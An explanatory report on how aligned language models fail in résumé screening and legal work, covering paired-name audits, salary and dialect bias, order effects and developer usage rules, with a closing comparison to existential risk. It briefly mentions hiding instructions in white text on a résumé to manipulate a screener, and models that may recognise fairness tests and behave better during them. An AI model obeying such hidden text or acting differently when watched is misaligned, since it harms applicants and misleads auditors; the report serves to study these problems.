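# Failures of Aligned Language Models in Hiring, Courts and Legal Work, and Whether Existential Risk Crowds Them Out

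## What aligned models are and how institutions use them

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. Employers use them to sort job applications, lawyers use them to research the law and draft filings, and some judges use them to summarise briefs and prepare parts of rulings. The output in all these uses can affect somebody's job, money or legal rights.

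Developers have trained these models to be helpful and to avoid doing harm. Researchers call models with that training "aligned", but the term doesn't mean they always behave that way.

### From predicting text to following rules

Developers build a model in two stages. In the first, the model works through an enormous body of text and, at each position, assigns a probability to every possible next word. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next word a little more probable. Training thus lowers the sum of −log p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁) over the whole text, where p is the probability the model gave to the actual word wₜ after the words before it. The formula doesn't measure truth or fairness, so learning to predict a false sentence that many people have written lowers the sum just as learning to predict a true one does.

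In *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021), a survey from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues argued that training on human text leads to two kinds of harm. A model that reproduces human writing faithfully also reproduces the stereotypes in it, and a method that learns which words follow which is poorly suited to separating correct statements from incorrect ones. Since the survey, which predates ChatGPT, developers have worked on both faults, partly by connecting models to search engines and legal databases, but models still learn first from human text.

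Everything after that first pass is post-training. Developers first show the model sample conversations that demonstrate how they want it to respond. Then people, or other models working from a written list of principles, compare pairs of answers and mark the better one. Developers use these comparisons to train a scoring program that predicts which answer a rater would prefer, and adjust the language model towards answers that score well. Where a program can check the answer, as in much of mathematics and coding, developers can reward correct results directly. The resulting model follows instructions, declines some requests and mostly keeps to its developer's published rules of conduct.

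Such a model can still decide badly. For example, it might score one applicant at 82 and another with the same record at 79, and give a courteous and sensible explanation for each score. A rater who sees only one of the explanations has nothing to object to, because the unequal treatment shows only when the two scores are compared. Raters can also miss inaccuracies. A rater who does not look up a court case cannot tell a real citation from a well-formed invention, and may well prefer the more confident answer.

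Whether a model's behavior is lawful depends on facts outside the conversation. A model breaks no rule of conduct by marking down applicants for gaps in employment, but a court may still find disparate impact if most of the gaps belong to women who took time off to raise children and the employer cannot justify the criterion. In discrimination law, disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification, regardless of intent.

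OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tells customers in its *Usage policies* (2026) that its rules are "no substitute for legal requirements, professional duties, or ethical obligations". Its business terms make the customer solely responsible for judging whether an output is accurate and fit for the purpose.

### One job application and one legal question

Employers screen applicants in different ways, so this example combines uses recorded by SHRM, the American association of human-resources professionals, and by Resume Genius (2026), which sells a résumé builder.

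A woman is one of 400 applicants for a job as a payroll clerk. A model has probably helped to draft the advertisement. A parser extracts the employers, dates and qualifications from her résumé and sorts them into fields. If it misreads a date, her record may show a two-year career gap that never happened, and every later step will use the faulty record. A model then receives the job description and her record, with an instruction to score the match, and returns a number and a short reason. The software ranks all 400 applicants by score. A recruiter opens the top thirty applications, invites ten people to interview, and uses a scheduling tool to arrange the times. A model may summarise the interviews and recommend somebody, but the hiring manager decides.

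A person can step in at nearly every point. The recruiter can rewrite the criteria, read further down the list or ignore the scores, and the manager can overrule the recommendation. But much of the outcome already depends on the ranking. If the payroll clerk comes 180th, nobody opens her file, so she is passed over without anyone deciding to reject her.

Suppose an employer dismisses a warehouse worker two weeks after he complains about unpaid overtime. The worker asks a lawyer whether he can sue, and the lawyer asks a research tool. A specialised legal product first retrieves cases and statutes from a database, and the model bases its answer on them. A general chatbot may search the web or may answer from what it learned in training. The model drafts a memo and, some weeks later, a brief. The lawyer can check every cited authority before signing, and the employer's lawyer has good reason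 to check them again.

A judge's law clerk may have a model summarise both sides' filings. Bloomberg Law's *Courts Explore More AI Use as Lawyers Take the Lead, Judges Say* (2026) reports that federal judges have tried such tools for procedural histories, jury instructions and questions to ask at hearings, and that a magistrate judge in Florida used one during a hearing to research a point that had just come up. A model could also recommend who should win. The judge signs the ruling and is responsible for it, and a higher court can reverse it.

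Court filings go through more checks than hiring decisions do. The opposing party gains by finding mistakes, and the case leaves a public record. In hiring, no opposing party checks the model's score, no ruling is published, and the applicant may not know that a model scored her. Errors in court filings therefore tend to surface in documents that anyone can read, while errors in hiring tend to surface only when a researcher runs an experiment or an applicant sues.

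### How many recruiters, lawyers and judges use AI

Most lawyers in recent American surveys use AI. *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (State Bar of Texas, 2026) reports that 62% of Texas attorneys use it, up from 30% two years earlier. Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) puts the share at 83%, based on a survey of more than 700 lawyers. *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (LawNext, 2026) covers a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am. Nearly seven in ten used AI, but most firms had no formal AI policy or training programme. Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026) reports that 47% of law-firm attorneys used AI at least three times a week, up from 27% in 2025.

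Legal research was the most common use in Texas. Users named ChatGPT more often than any other tool (63%), and 30% named the leading specialised product.

*Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (Jaitley, Linna and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on judges because its sample was random. The survey went to 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in judicial work, but only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. Respondents tended to use specialised legal tools, mostly for research. One in five formally prohibited AI in chambers, one in three permitted it, and about one in four had no official policy.

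The main weakness is that 390 judges did not answer. If none of them used AI, the share in the whole sample would be about 14%, and if all of them did, it would be about 91%. Neither extreme is believable, but the gap between them is a reason not to rely heavily on the 60%.

State courts look similar, though the evidence is thinner. In Thomson Reuters Institute's *Staffing, Operations & Technology* (2026), a survey of 116 judges and court staff, about half of the judges and law clerks used AI for legal research. Respondents mostly relied on public chatbots, and only slightly more than a tenth said that their court had built AI tools into its operations. Thomson Reuters sells legal AI products, so it has a commercial interest in this gap between individual use and official adoption. Law360's *Judges Using AI For Some Tasks, But Cautious About Risks* reported that every judge in one study used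 generative AI. That study, the National Center for State Courts' *Judicial use of generative AI*, consisted of thirteen interviews with early adopters, so it can't be used to estimate an adoption rate.

Survey estimates of AI use in hiring vary widely. SHRM surveyed 1,908 human-resources professionals in December 2025, and 27% said their organisation used AI in recruiting. Six months later, Resume Genius polled hiring managers and found that 87% used AI somewhere in the process and 58% used it to screen résumés. (The company gives its sample as 1,500 in one place and 1,000 in another.) Part of the difference may come from the question, since a manager who pastes a résumé into a chatbot counts as a user even if the employer has never bought a screening system.

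Two polls point in different directions on whether software rejects people by itself, the question that matters most to applicants. In MyPerfectResume's *AI Is Now Deciding Who Gets Hired & Who Gets Cut* (2026), 65% of employers said that AI rejects some candidates before any human review. *8 in 10 Hiring Managers Say They Use AI* (Bramwell, 2026) reports an earlier Resume Genius poll of 1,000 hiring managers, in which 79% said that their companies used AI in hiring, but mainly to support administrative and early-stage tasks, not to replace human decisions. Both companies sell résumé help to worried job seekers. Some respondents may also have counted older filters as AI, such as automatic rejection for lacking a work permit, and none of these hiring surveys separates language models from other software. How often a language model's low score leads to rejection without human review remains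 unknown.

### What the developers require

The three largest American developers restrict how customers may use their models in hiring and law, and all rely on a human to make that use safe.

The most detailed rules are in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which took effect on 12 November 2026 according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. They apply to anyone who uses Claude to screen, rank, advance or reject candidates, to advise a person on a legal matter, or to recommend the outcome of a civil case. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must "meaningfully review" it before anyone acts on it. The applicant or client must also be told that AI played a part. Anthropic forbids using Claude to make or suggest decisions on criminal charges, sentences or early release.

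These rules cover more than Anthropic's 2025 rules, which applied the high-risk requirements only to outputs that consumers see and so arguably left out an employer's in-house ranking tool. Internal research and drafting are still exempt as long as they are not themselves the recommendation. The lawyer's memo on the dismissed warehouse worker would therefore seem to be exempt, but the advice the lawyer gives him based on that memo would be covered.

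OpenAI's rules, effective from 20 November 2026, ban automating high-stakes actions without human review and list employment and legal matters among the sensitive areas. They also ban tools that give tailored advice of a kind that requires a licence, unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans automated decisions that materially harm individual rights "without human supervision", and also names employment and law. Supervision is a looser requirement than review, because someone who oversees a screening system without reading any applications could plausibly claim to supervise it.

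A recruiter who reads only the top thirty files probably hasn't meaningfully reviewed the other 370 rankings, including that of the applicant in 180th place, though a customer could argue otherwise. Disclosure is easier to test. In the Resume Genius poll, one in five hiring teams said they do not tell candidates about their use of AI, and any of them using Claude would be in breach. The usual penalty is loss of access to the product, and none of the three policies sets out a remedy for the person affected.

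### Four ways these systems fail

Unequal treatment means people with equivalent records get different results because of who they are, or because of something that signals it, such as a name, a dialect or an address. Researchers can look for it by submitting the same application under different names. In the payroll clerk's case, it would change the rating by a few points, a difference nobody would have a reason to question.

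Models also make things up. In legal work, the typical invention is a citation to an authority that does not exist, or one that combines the name of one case with the reference of another. In hiring, a summary may credit an applicant with a certificate she never earned or omit one she did. These errors are dangerous because they look right. A made-up case, for example, has a plausible court, year and page number.

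Some decisions are unstable because models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question can get a different answer on a second run. With an order effect, which is more systematic, the decision changes only because the candidates or the two sides' arguments came in a different order. People can also manipulate a model deliberately, for instance by hiding an instruction in white text on a résumé. All of these problems can occur without prejudice or false statements. For example, a ruling can be accurate in every sentence but still arbitrary because it depended on whose brief came first.

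The remaining failure occurs when the people using a model accept a recommendation they should have overruled, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. Suppose a screening tool gets 5% of 10,000 applications wrong and reviewers catch six in ten of those errors. Two hundred people still get the wrong result, now with a reviewer's approval. These numbers are invented, but all three developers' policies depend on human review as a safeguard, so whether they work depends on the real error rates and how many errors reviewers catch.

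### How existential risk differs

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. With AI, the usual worries are that systems will escape human control and that people will use AI to build weapons of mass destruction.

Extinction would be a far larger harm than a biased ranking, though a biased ranking is not always a small matter. When many employers rent the same model, one quirk can shut the same person out of hundreds of jobs. The two harms differ more sharply in whether anyone can correct them. An employer can reopen an application and an appeal court can set aside a ruling, even if the applicant never gets the lost year back, but nobody can reverse extinction. Hiring and court errors also fall on particular people, often those with the least money to fight back, while extinction would affect everyone alive and everyone who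 might have lived later.

Failures in hiring and legal work differ from existential risk most of all in the evidence available. Hiring and legal decisions happen by the million, so researchers can repeat them with one detail changed and count the outcomes. Those who study existential risk have no extinctions to count, so they have to reason from models' measured abilities, misbehaviour in tests and forecasts, and they disagree widely about what this evidence shows.

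Existential risk may be real even though the evidence for present harms is stronger. Weidinger and colleagues limited their scope to exclude risks that depended on capabilities several years away, and they pointed readers to the literature on existential risk. They finished their work in 2021, so some of those years have already passed.

*Are large language models worth it?* (Carlini, 2025) compares people worried about AI's present harms and people worried about extinction to protesters outside a coal plant. Some protesters live next door and breathe the ash, others live far away and fear for the climate, and both are right about the plant. Carlini works at Anthropic and asks readers to bear that in mind. The comparison is limited because shutting the plant would address both complaints, whereas auditing a résumé screener does little to keep a far more capable system under control, and both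 kinds of work need people and money. The comparison also doesn't show whether talk of extinction actually draws those resources away from present harms.

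## Hiring tests that change only the applicant's name

The standard test for unequal treatment in hiring is the paired-name audit. Researchers submit the same application under two names, for example one common among White Americans and one common among Black Americans, and count how often each version advances. The callback gap is the difference between the two rates, in percentage points. Because the applications are otherwise identical, a consistent gap must be due to the name.

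### What human employers did

*Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?* (Bertrand and Mullainathan, 2004) describes the best-known early version of this test on human employers. In 2001 and 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,870 invented résumés. They chose first names from Massachusetts birth records and asked people in public places in Chicago which race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome because many of the people they asked did not see these names as distinctively Black, although the birth records showed that they were. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger and two weaker résumés and randomly chose one from each pair to have a distinctively Black name.

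Résumés with White names got callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.20 percentage points. A White applicant would need to answer about ten advertisements to get one callback, and a Black applicant about fifteen. A stronger résumé raised the White callback rate from 8.50% to 10.79%, but the Black rate only from 6.19% to 6.70%. Most employers called back none of the applicants. Of those who treated the names differently, more than two-thirds favoured the White applicants and the rest favoured the Black ones, so the overall gap averages over employers who favoured different groups.

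*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (Kline, Rose and Walters, 2022) repeated the experiment with 83,643 applications to entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. The companies contacted 25.1% of applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth that discriminated most accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On average, the companies contacted men and women at equal rates, because those that favoured men offset those that favoured women.

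These two gaps, 3.2 and 2.1 points, are the human baseline for the tests on language models. Bertrand and Mullainathan listed weaknesses that apply to both kinds of test. Callbacks don't show who gets hired or at what salary, a reader may not notice what a name suggests, and people with racially distinctive names don't represent everyone in their group. Tests on models have the further weakness that they measure responses to prompts the researchers wrote, whereas the field experiments measured how real employers treated applications they believed were real.

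### A reversal after 2023

Early audits of language models produced conflicting results about which groups the models favoured. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026), a review of this work, lists Tamkin and colleagues (2023) and Gaebler and colleagues (2024) among those who found that models favoured women and minority applicants, and several other teams who found penalties against minorities. An and colleagues (2025) had a GPT model score about 361,000 résumés. *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model scored women higher and Black men lower. *Evaluating Bias in LLMs for Job-Resume Matching* (2025) reports that early Mistral models gave Asian candidates lower scores than White ones, but that racial and gender bias was largely under control in the GPT-4 series and recent Llama models. The audits differed in models,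 résumés, prompts and measures all at once, so comparing them could not explain why their results conflicted.

In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) removed much of that confusion by giving 14 models the same test. They took about 6,000 real entry-level job postings, sampled to resemble the employers in the Kline experiment, and wrote four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and decide whether to offer a phone screen, answering only "yes" or "no". Each model judged 24,024 pairs, one application at a time. They set the models to always pick the most probable answer and switched off the GPT-5 model's hidden reasoning.

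The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, advanced applicants with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than applicants with Black names. It made the same decision for both applicants in most of the 24,024 pairs, but it advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 pairs and only the Black-named applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total.

McNemar's test checks whether luck could produce so uneven a split. It ignores the pairs with matching answers and treats the other 1,396 as coin tosses, so if names made no difference, about 698 should fall on each side. With b and c for the two counts, the statistic is

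χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 = 259,081 / 1,396 ≈ 186

(The 1 is a small correction for comparing whole numbers with a smooth curve.) By chance alone, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in one experiment out of twenty and 10.83 in one out of a thousand, so chance cannot plausibly explain a value of 186. A high value does not mean the gap is large, because with this many pairs even a gap of 0.61 points, the size of GPT-4o-mini's, easily passes the test. The four pairs for each posting are not fully independent, so Gao and colleagues resampled whole postings, which gave a 95% interval of 1.82 to 2.43 points.

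None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. In the table, a positive gap means the model favoured White or male names, and a negative gap means it favoured Black or female names. An asterisk marks a gap whose 95% interval excludes zero. The share of pairs with different answers is calculated from the counts that Gao and colleagues published. They date Claude Haiku 4.5 to October 2024, but the table uses October 2025, when Anthropic released it.

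| Model | Release | Share of "yes" answers, race test | Race gap (points) | Pairs with different answers, race test | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 91% | +2.12* | 5.8% | +1.92* |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 25% | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80* |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 48% | −0.61* | 3.8% | −1.85* |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 42% | −3.01* | 15.2% | −0.84* |
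| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 52% | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53* |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 40% | −0.37* | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 13% | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 44% | −1.04* | 9.2% | −2.12* |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2025 | 46% | −0.70* | 4.1% | −0.41* |
| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 58% | −0.40* | 6.9% | not tested |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 49% | −1.04* | 5.6% | −0.63* |
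| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 78% | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 53% | −0.67* | 2.3% | −0.18* |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 65% | −1.60* | 5.9% | −0.67* |

Testing 14 models makes it more likely that at least one will show a gap by chance. After a correction for this, the race gaps of Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast are no longer significant, and neither is Gemma's gender gap, but seven models still favour Black names.

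Gao and colleagues say that GPT-3.5-turbo's racial gap exceeds that of human employers, which they put at 1.6 points. But Kline and colleagues' main figure for employers is 2.1 points, so it's fairer to say that the two gaps are about the same. Even that comparison is loose, because the employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5-turbo accepted 91%. The model rejected roughly 8% of applicants with White names and 10% of those with Black names.

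A model with a gap near zero may still have responded to the names. GPT-oss-120b has one of the smallest racial gaps in the table, yet its answer differed between the two versions in 11.7% of pairs, twice as often as GPT-3.5-turbo's. The changes nearly cancelled out, with 1,382 one way and 1,421 the other, but that doesn't help an applicant who lost a callback. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with names, since a model can answer the same prompt differently on a second run, and the audit did not submit identical applications twice to measure how often that happens. GPT-oss-120b's answer was also yes for 13% of applications in the race test and 45% in the gender test. This jump, which Gao and colleagues don't explain, is a reason to treat that model's figures with caution.

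### Did alignment training cause it?

Gao and colleagues suggest that it did. They think models first absorbed a preference for White names from human text, then post-training pushed them past neutral, and later refinements brought some of them back. OpenAI's three main models fit this explanation, moving from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14.

The audit can't show that alignment caused the difference between GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini, because both had gone through post-training. Successive models also differ in size, architecture and training text. Meta released the two Llama models four months apart, yet their racial gaps, −3.01 and −0.16, differ by more than those of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o-mini.

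The "before" side of the comparison is also a single model, GPT-3.5-turbo, the only 2023 model in the panel. It may or may not have been typical of its generation, and other models of that period behaved differently. Gerszberg, Hamori and Lo (2026), in *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, tested an older set that included LLaMA 2, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Across all of them, the models were 14% more likely to hire women than men with the same résumé. Tamkin and colleagues had already found favouritism towards women and minorities in 2023.

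*Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026) has the same gap in its evidence. It tested six models and found 22 gender biases, all favouring women, and 21 racial or ethnic biases, all favouring minorities. It offers overcorrection in safety training as one hypothesis, but notes that a clean test would compare a base model, which has had only its initial training on text, with the post-trained version of the same model.

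*Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (2026) made that kind of comparison, though not with hiring decisions. It followed one model, OLMo 3, from the base version through three stages of post-training. When a profile left out the person's gender, the model had to assume one, and each stage made it more likely to assume a woman. The odds rose to 2.31, 2.77 and then 3.14 times those of the base model. If the base model had assumed a woman half the time, the last figure would mean about 76%. The base model's occupational stereotypes persisted throughout. Post-training can therefore shift a model's assumptions towards women, which makes the explanation plausible. A hiring test on the same series of models is needed to show whether post-training also changes who gets a callback, or has a similar effect for race.

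### An audit that found no gap

Vohra and Ravikiran began with another possible explanation for the conflicting audits, that their questions were in different formats. Lukk (2026) had asked models to distribute charitable aid. The models favoured minority claimants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some minority groups when ranking appeals side by side. If the same reversal occurred in other tasks, two honest audits of the same model could reach opposite conclusions.

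Vohra and Ravikiran sent 40,726 requests to Claude Sonnet 5, Qwen3.5-397B, GPT-5.6 Terra, Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They invented twelve profiles each for hiring, lending and medical triage, and submitted every profile under 40 names. The models rated single applications from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications together. For each field and format, the researchers compared Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants with White ones, and women with men, which made 36 comparisons in total. About two of these would be expected to look significant by chance at the usual 5% threshold. After the researchers corrected for the number of tests, none of the differences was statistically significant.

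The reversal didn't appear either. The closest result to a gap in hiring was in the ratings, where Black names scored 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, with an interval of 0.002 to 0.092 before correction. In the yes-or-no format, the gap between Black and White names was 0.2 percentage points, and the interval rules out a gap much larger than half a percentage point in either direction.

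A test can also find nothing because it is too weak. To check for this, Vohra and Ravikiran added artificial disparities of known size to the triage rankings and tried to recover them with their analysis. It estimated a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19. For disparities of 0.10 and 0.05, the estimates were 0.08 and 0.03, but their intervals included zero. The method can therefore detect moderate disparities, but it does not reliably detect ones as small as those in dispute. The researchers did not run this check on the hiring data.

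The equivalence bounds are better evidence. An equivalence test checks whether the data rule out a difference big enough to matter, whereas an ordinary test checks only whether they are compatible with no difference. Researchers must choose the size of that difference beforehand, and Vohra and Ravikiran used the effects that Lukk had published, 0.090 rating points and 0.067 rank positions. If the whole 90% interval for a gap lies within that margin, the data exclude a gap of the published size.

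For hiring ratings, the far end of the interval was 0.084, just inside the limit. The first sample of rankings was too small, and the far end of its interval was 0.174. The researchers then collected rankings of 12,000 more applications, which brought the far end down to 0.052, also inside the limit. They disclosed that they had ordered the extra data after seeing the first result, but a test with a sample size fixed in advance would be more convincing. In lending and triage, the ranking data could not rule out an effect of the published size.

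The null result is not easy to reconcile with Gao's small gaps. The 13 later models in Gao's panel favoured Black names by about 0.8 points on average, a larger gap than Vohra and Ravikiran's interval for yes-or-no decisions allows. Only Qwen3.5-397B was in both panels, so the other models Vohra and Ravikiran tested may have smaller gaps. The number of job applications could also matter. A name can change a yes-or-no decision only when the application is borderline, and Vohra and Ravikiran's twelve hiring profiles may include few that are. By contrast, Gao and colleagues varied both the applicants and the jobs across thousands of postings.

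Vohra and Ravikiran nearly reported a false racial gap of their own. Rewording the instructions seemed to shift ratings against Black names by 0.32 standard deviations. But the Black names in that part of the experiment had gone to weaker applications, and the effect fell to 0.01 when they compared the same applications.

### Recognised tests and the first place on the list

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. A model that recognises a discrimination test might behave better during the test than at work, and a paired-name audit can be easy to recognise. In the most obvious version of their audit, Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under four names, one for each racial group. In separate sessions, they showed the models the same request and asked what it was for. The models chose a fairness test every time when given a list of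 possible purposes, and described it as one 89% of the time when asked to answer in their own words.

The models also ranked all four applicants equally in all of these transparent tests. They did the same when the four copies differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so the ties probably occurred because the applications were otherwise identical and the instructions allowed equal ranks, rather than because the models were fair or were behaving well for an examiner. A transparent ranking test of this kind would not reveal a preference even if the model had one.

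The ranking results therefore come from disguised tests, which mixed applications of different quality and rotated the names so that each group appeared equally often at each quality level and in each position. When models chose a purpose from the list, they still labelled 70% of the disguised sets as fairness tests, but they also gave that label to 74% of sets with no racial contrast, which suggests that the list prompted the answer. When they answered in their own words, they mentioned fairness or bias for only 2% of the disguised sets and for none of the single applications.

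That is mildly reassuring about Gao's audit, which also presented applications one at a time, though Gao and colleagues did not check whether models recognised the test. A model's later description of a request is only indirect evidence, and does not establish that the model recognised the test while deciding or that recognition changed the decision.

The disguised rankings did show an order effect. The application listed first gained 0.11 rank positions (interval 0.03 to 0.18). That is 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic effect on the same measure. The interval for the difference between the two includes zero, so the data support calling the order effect comparable to the largest demographic effect, but not reliably larger.

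When a recruiter pastes several applications into a chatbot and asks for a ranking, the chatbot can favor the one listed first. A tool that scores each of the payroll clerk's 400 competitors separately avoids this problem because there is no list. Shuffling the applications over several runs and averaging the ranks would spread the advantage evenly, but a recruiter who doesn't know about the effect has no reason to do this.

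### Adding an employer to the prompt

Neither of these audits told the model much about the employer. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) found that such details can matter a lot.

The researchers began with simple prompts and four different instructions against bias, from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed set of fairness principles. The gaps were close to zero, as earlier researchers had found. Then they kept the instructions and added a company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash developed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Across all conditions, the gaps reached 12 points and always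 favoured Black over White applicants and women over men.

Karvonen and Marks tested whether diversity language on the careers page of Meta, one of the companies, caused the gaps. When they deleted it, the gaps stayed about the same. Asking the commercial models to reason before answering removed the racial gap, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gao's results come from one-word answers to a plain prompt, so a different format or a more selective employer might give a different gap, and nobody could predict it from the table.

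Karvonen and Marks examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the applicant's apparent race or gender changed. The model's written reasoning never mentioned race or gender.

The largest of these gaps exceed any in Gao's table, but they come from models released in 2024 and 2025, and the real résumés all belonged to information-technology workers. The prompts generally lacked the detailed job description that a real screening tool would have. Vohra and Ravikiran's null result comes from tests that covered newer models but used minimal prompts, so it does not show that newer models no longer have the problem.

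### Instructions and internal edits

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to be fair. Tamkin and colleagues found that this worked well in simple scenarios, but Karvonen and Marks found that it failed once they added an employer to the scenario. Gerszberg and colleagues tried asking models to uphold diversity, equity and inclusion, and asking them to give reasons. Neither reliably reduced bias, though asking for reasons made the models 15% to 40% less likely to hire applicants overall, depending on the version of the test.

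Removing names from résumés is another option, but other details can also reveal an applicant's race. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymous résumés. Models favoured applicants linked to Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown and Emory.

Their own remedy works inside the model. As a model reads, it represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about White applicants and for texts about Black applicants. The difference between the averages, after rescaling, gives a direction u of length 1 that tracks race. They then took b, the midpoint between the two groups along that direction, and replaced every activation v with

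v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u

Here ⟨v, u⟩ measures how far v lies along the race direction. If the White average is 3 and the Black average is 1, the midpoint is 2. An activation at 3 moves down to 2, and one at 1 moves up to 2. Everything at right angles to that direction doesn't change. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, at every layer of the model and every position in the text.

In the four open models they tested, the edit usually reduced gaps to less than 1 point and always to less than 2.5. They found the directions using synthetic text, but the edit also worked on real résumés and even on the college affiliations. An earlier attempt by Nguyen and Tan (2025) cut bias by only about half and transferred poorly to new prompts.

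The edit lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and by 3.7 for Gemma-3 12B. Making the edit also requires access to the model's internals. An employer running an open model could apply it, but one that uses Claude or GPT would depend on the developer.

### A callback and a salary can favour different people

Most of these audits measure only callbacks. Gerszberg and colleagues also asked the models what salary to offer, and found that most of the older models they tested offered women less than men, even though those models were more willing to hire women. The gap was under three cents on the dollar across all industries. It was largest in one model's offers for consulting jobs, where women were offered 89 cents for each dollar offered to men.

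Keita and colleagues tested salary estimates using twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, covering two genders and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior expert with fairness training. In both roles, every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The fairness-trained role did not consistently narrow the gap, and telling the models to consider only the name usually widened it. Racial differences varied much more between models than the gender gap did.

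The female versions changed titles, pronouns and descriptions as well as the name. They used titles such as "Mrs." and warmer descriptions, such as "understanding" where the male version might have "technical". To separate these effects, Keita and colleagues took 300 of the résumés and swapped the name lines and the descriptions separately. Male-coded descriptions raised the salary in every case. With the descriptions held constant, a male name, title and pronouns still raised the ordinary recruiter's estimate by 1.2% to 1.5% in three of the four models they could retest, but had no clear effect in GPT-4o-mini. In the senior role, they had a clear effect in only one model.

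A company could therefore run a paired-name audit on callbacks, find that its model slightly favours women, and still offer them lower starting salaries by using the same model to set pay. On a $50,000 job, the name line would change the salary by roughly $600 to $735 a year in those three models.

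## Hiring tests of dialect, writing style, hidden instructions and job performance

Name audits have found mostly small gaps in recent models, but they can't detect whether a model reacts to the way an applicant writes or follows instructions hidden in a résumé. They also don't measure whether a model picks good candidates, so a screener that chose at random would pass.

### Dialect

In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from linguistics in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard American English. In one pair, "I be so happy when I wake up" becomes "I am so happy when I wake up". They put each text into a prompt that didn't mention race, such as "a person who says … tends to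 be", and recorded the probability the model gave to words like "intelligent" and "lazy".

For a word x and n pairs of texts, the strength of the association is roughly

q(x) = (1/n) Σ log [P(x | aᵢ) / P(x | sᵢ)]

where aᵢ is the African American English version of a text and sᵢ the standard one. A positive value means the model links the word more closely with African American English. If "lazy" had a probability of 2% after one version and 1% after the other, that pair would contribute log 2, or about 0.69.

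Hofmann and colleagues tested twelve versions of five models, the newest being GPT-4. The models linked African American English to adjectives more negative than any that Americans had chosen for African Americans in surveys since 1933. But when asked directly about African Americans, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced only positive adjectives.

The dialect also affected decisions. Models linked African American English least with jobs such as psychologist, professor and economist, and most with jobs such as cook, soldier and guard. Jobs with a stronger link to the dialect tended to have lower prestige, though the link accounted for only about a fifth of the variation in prestige.

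In one experiment, language models judged an imaginary defendant accused of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text the defendant had written. The models convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. In another experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder and the models had to choose between life in prison and death. They chose death 27.7% of the time for African American English and 22.8% for standard English.

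The experiments show that dialect alone can shift a model's judgment, but they don't show how much it would do so in a case with real evidence. No court would try someone on an unrelated tweet, and the models had to pick one of two words, so they couldn't answer that the tweet was irrelevant. Ten of the twelve versions were also small models that predated ChatGPT and had no training on human feedback.

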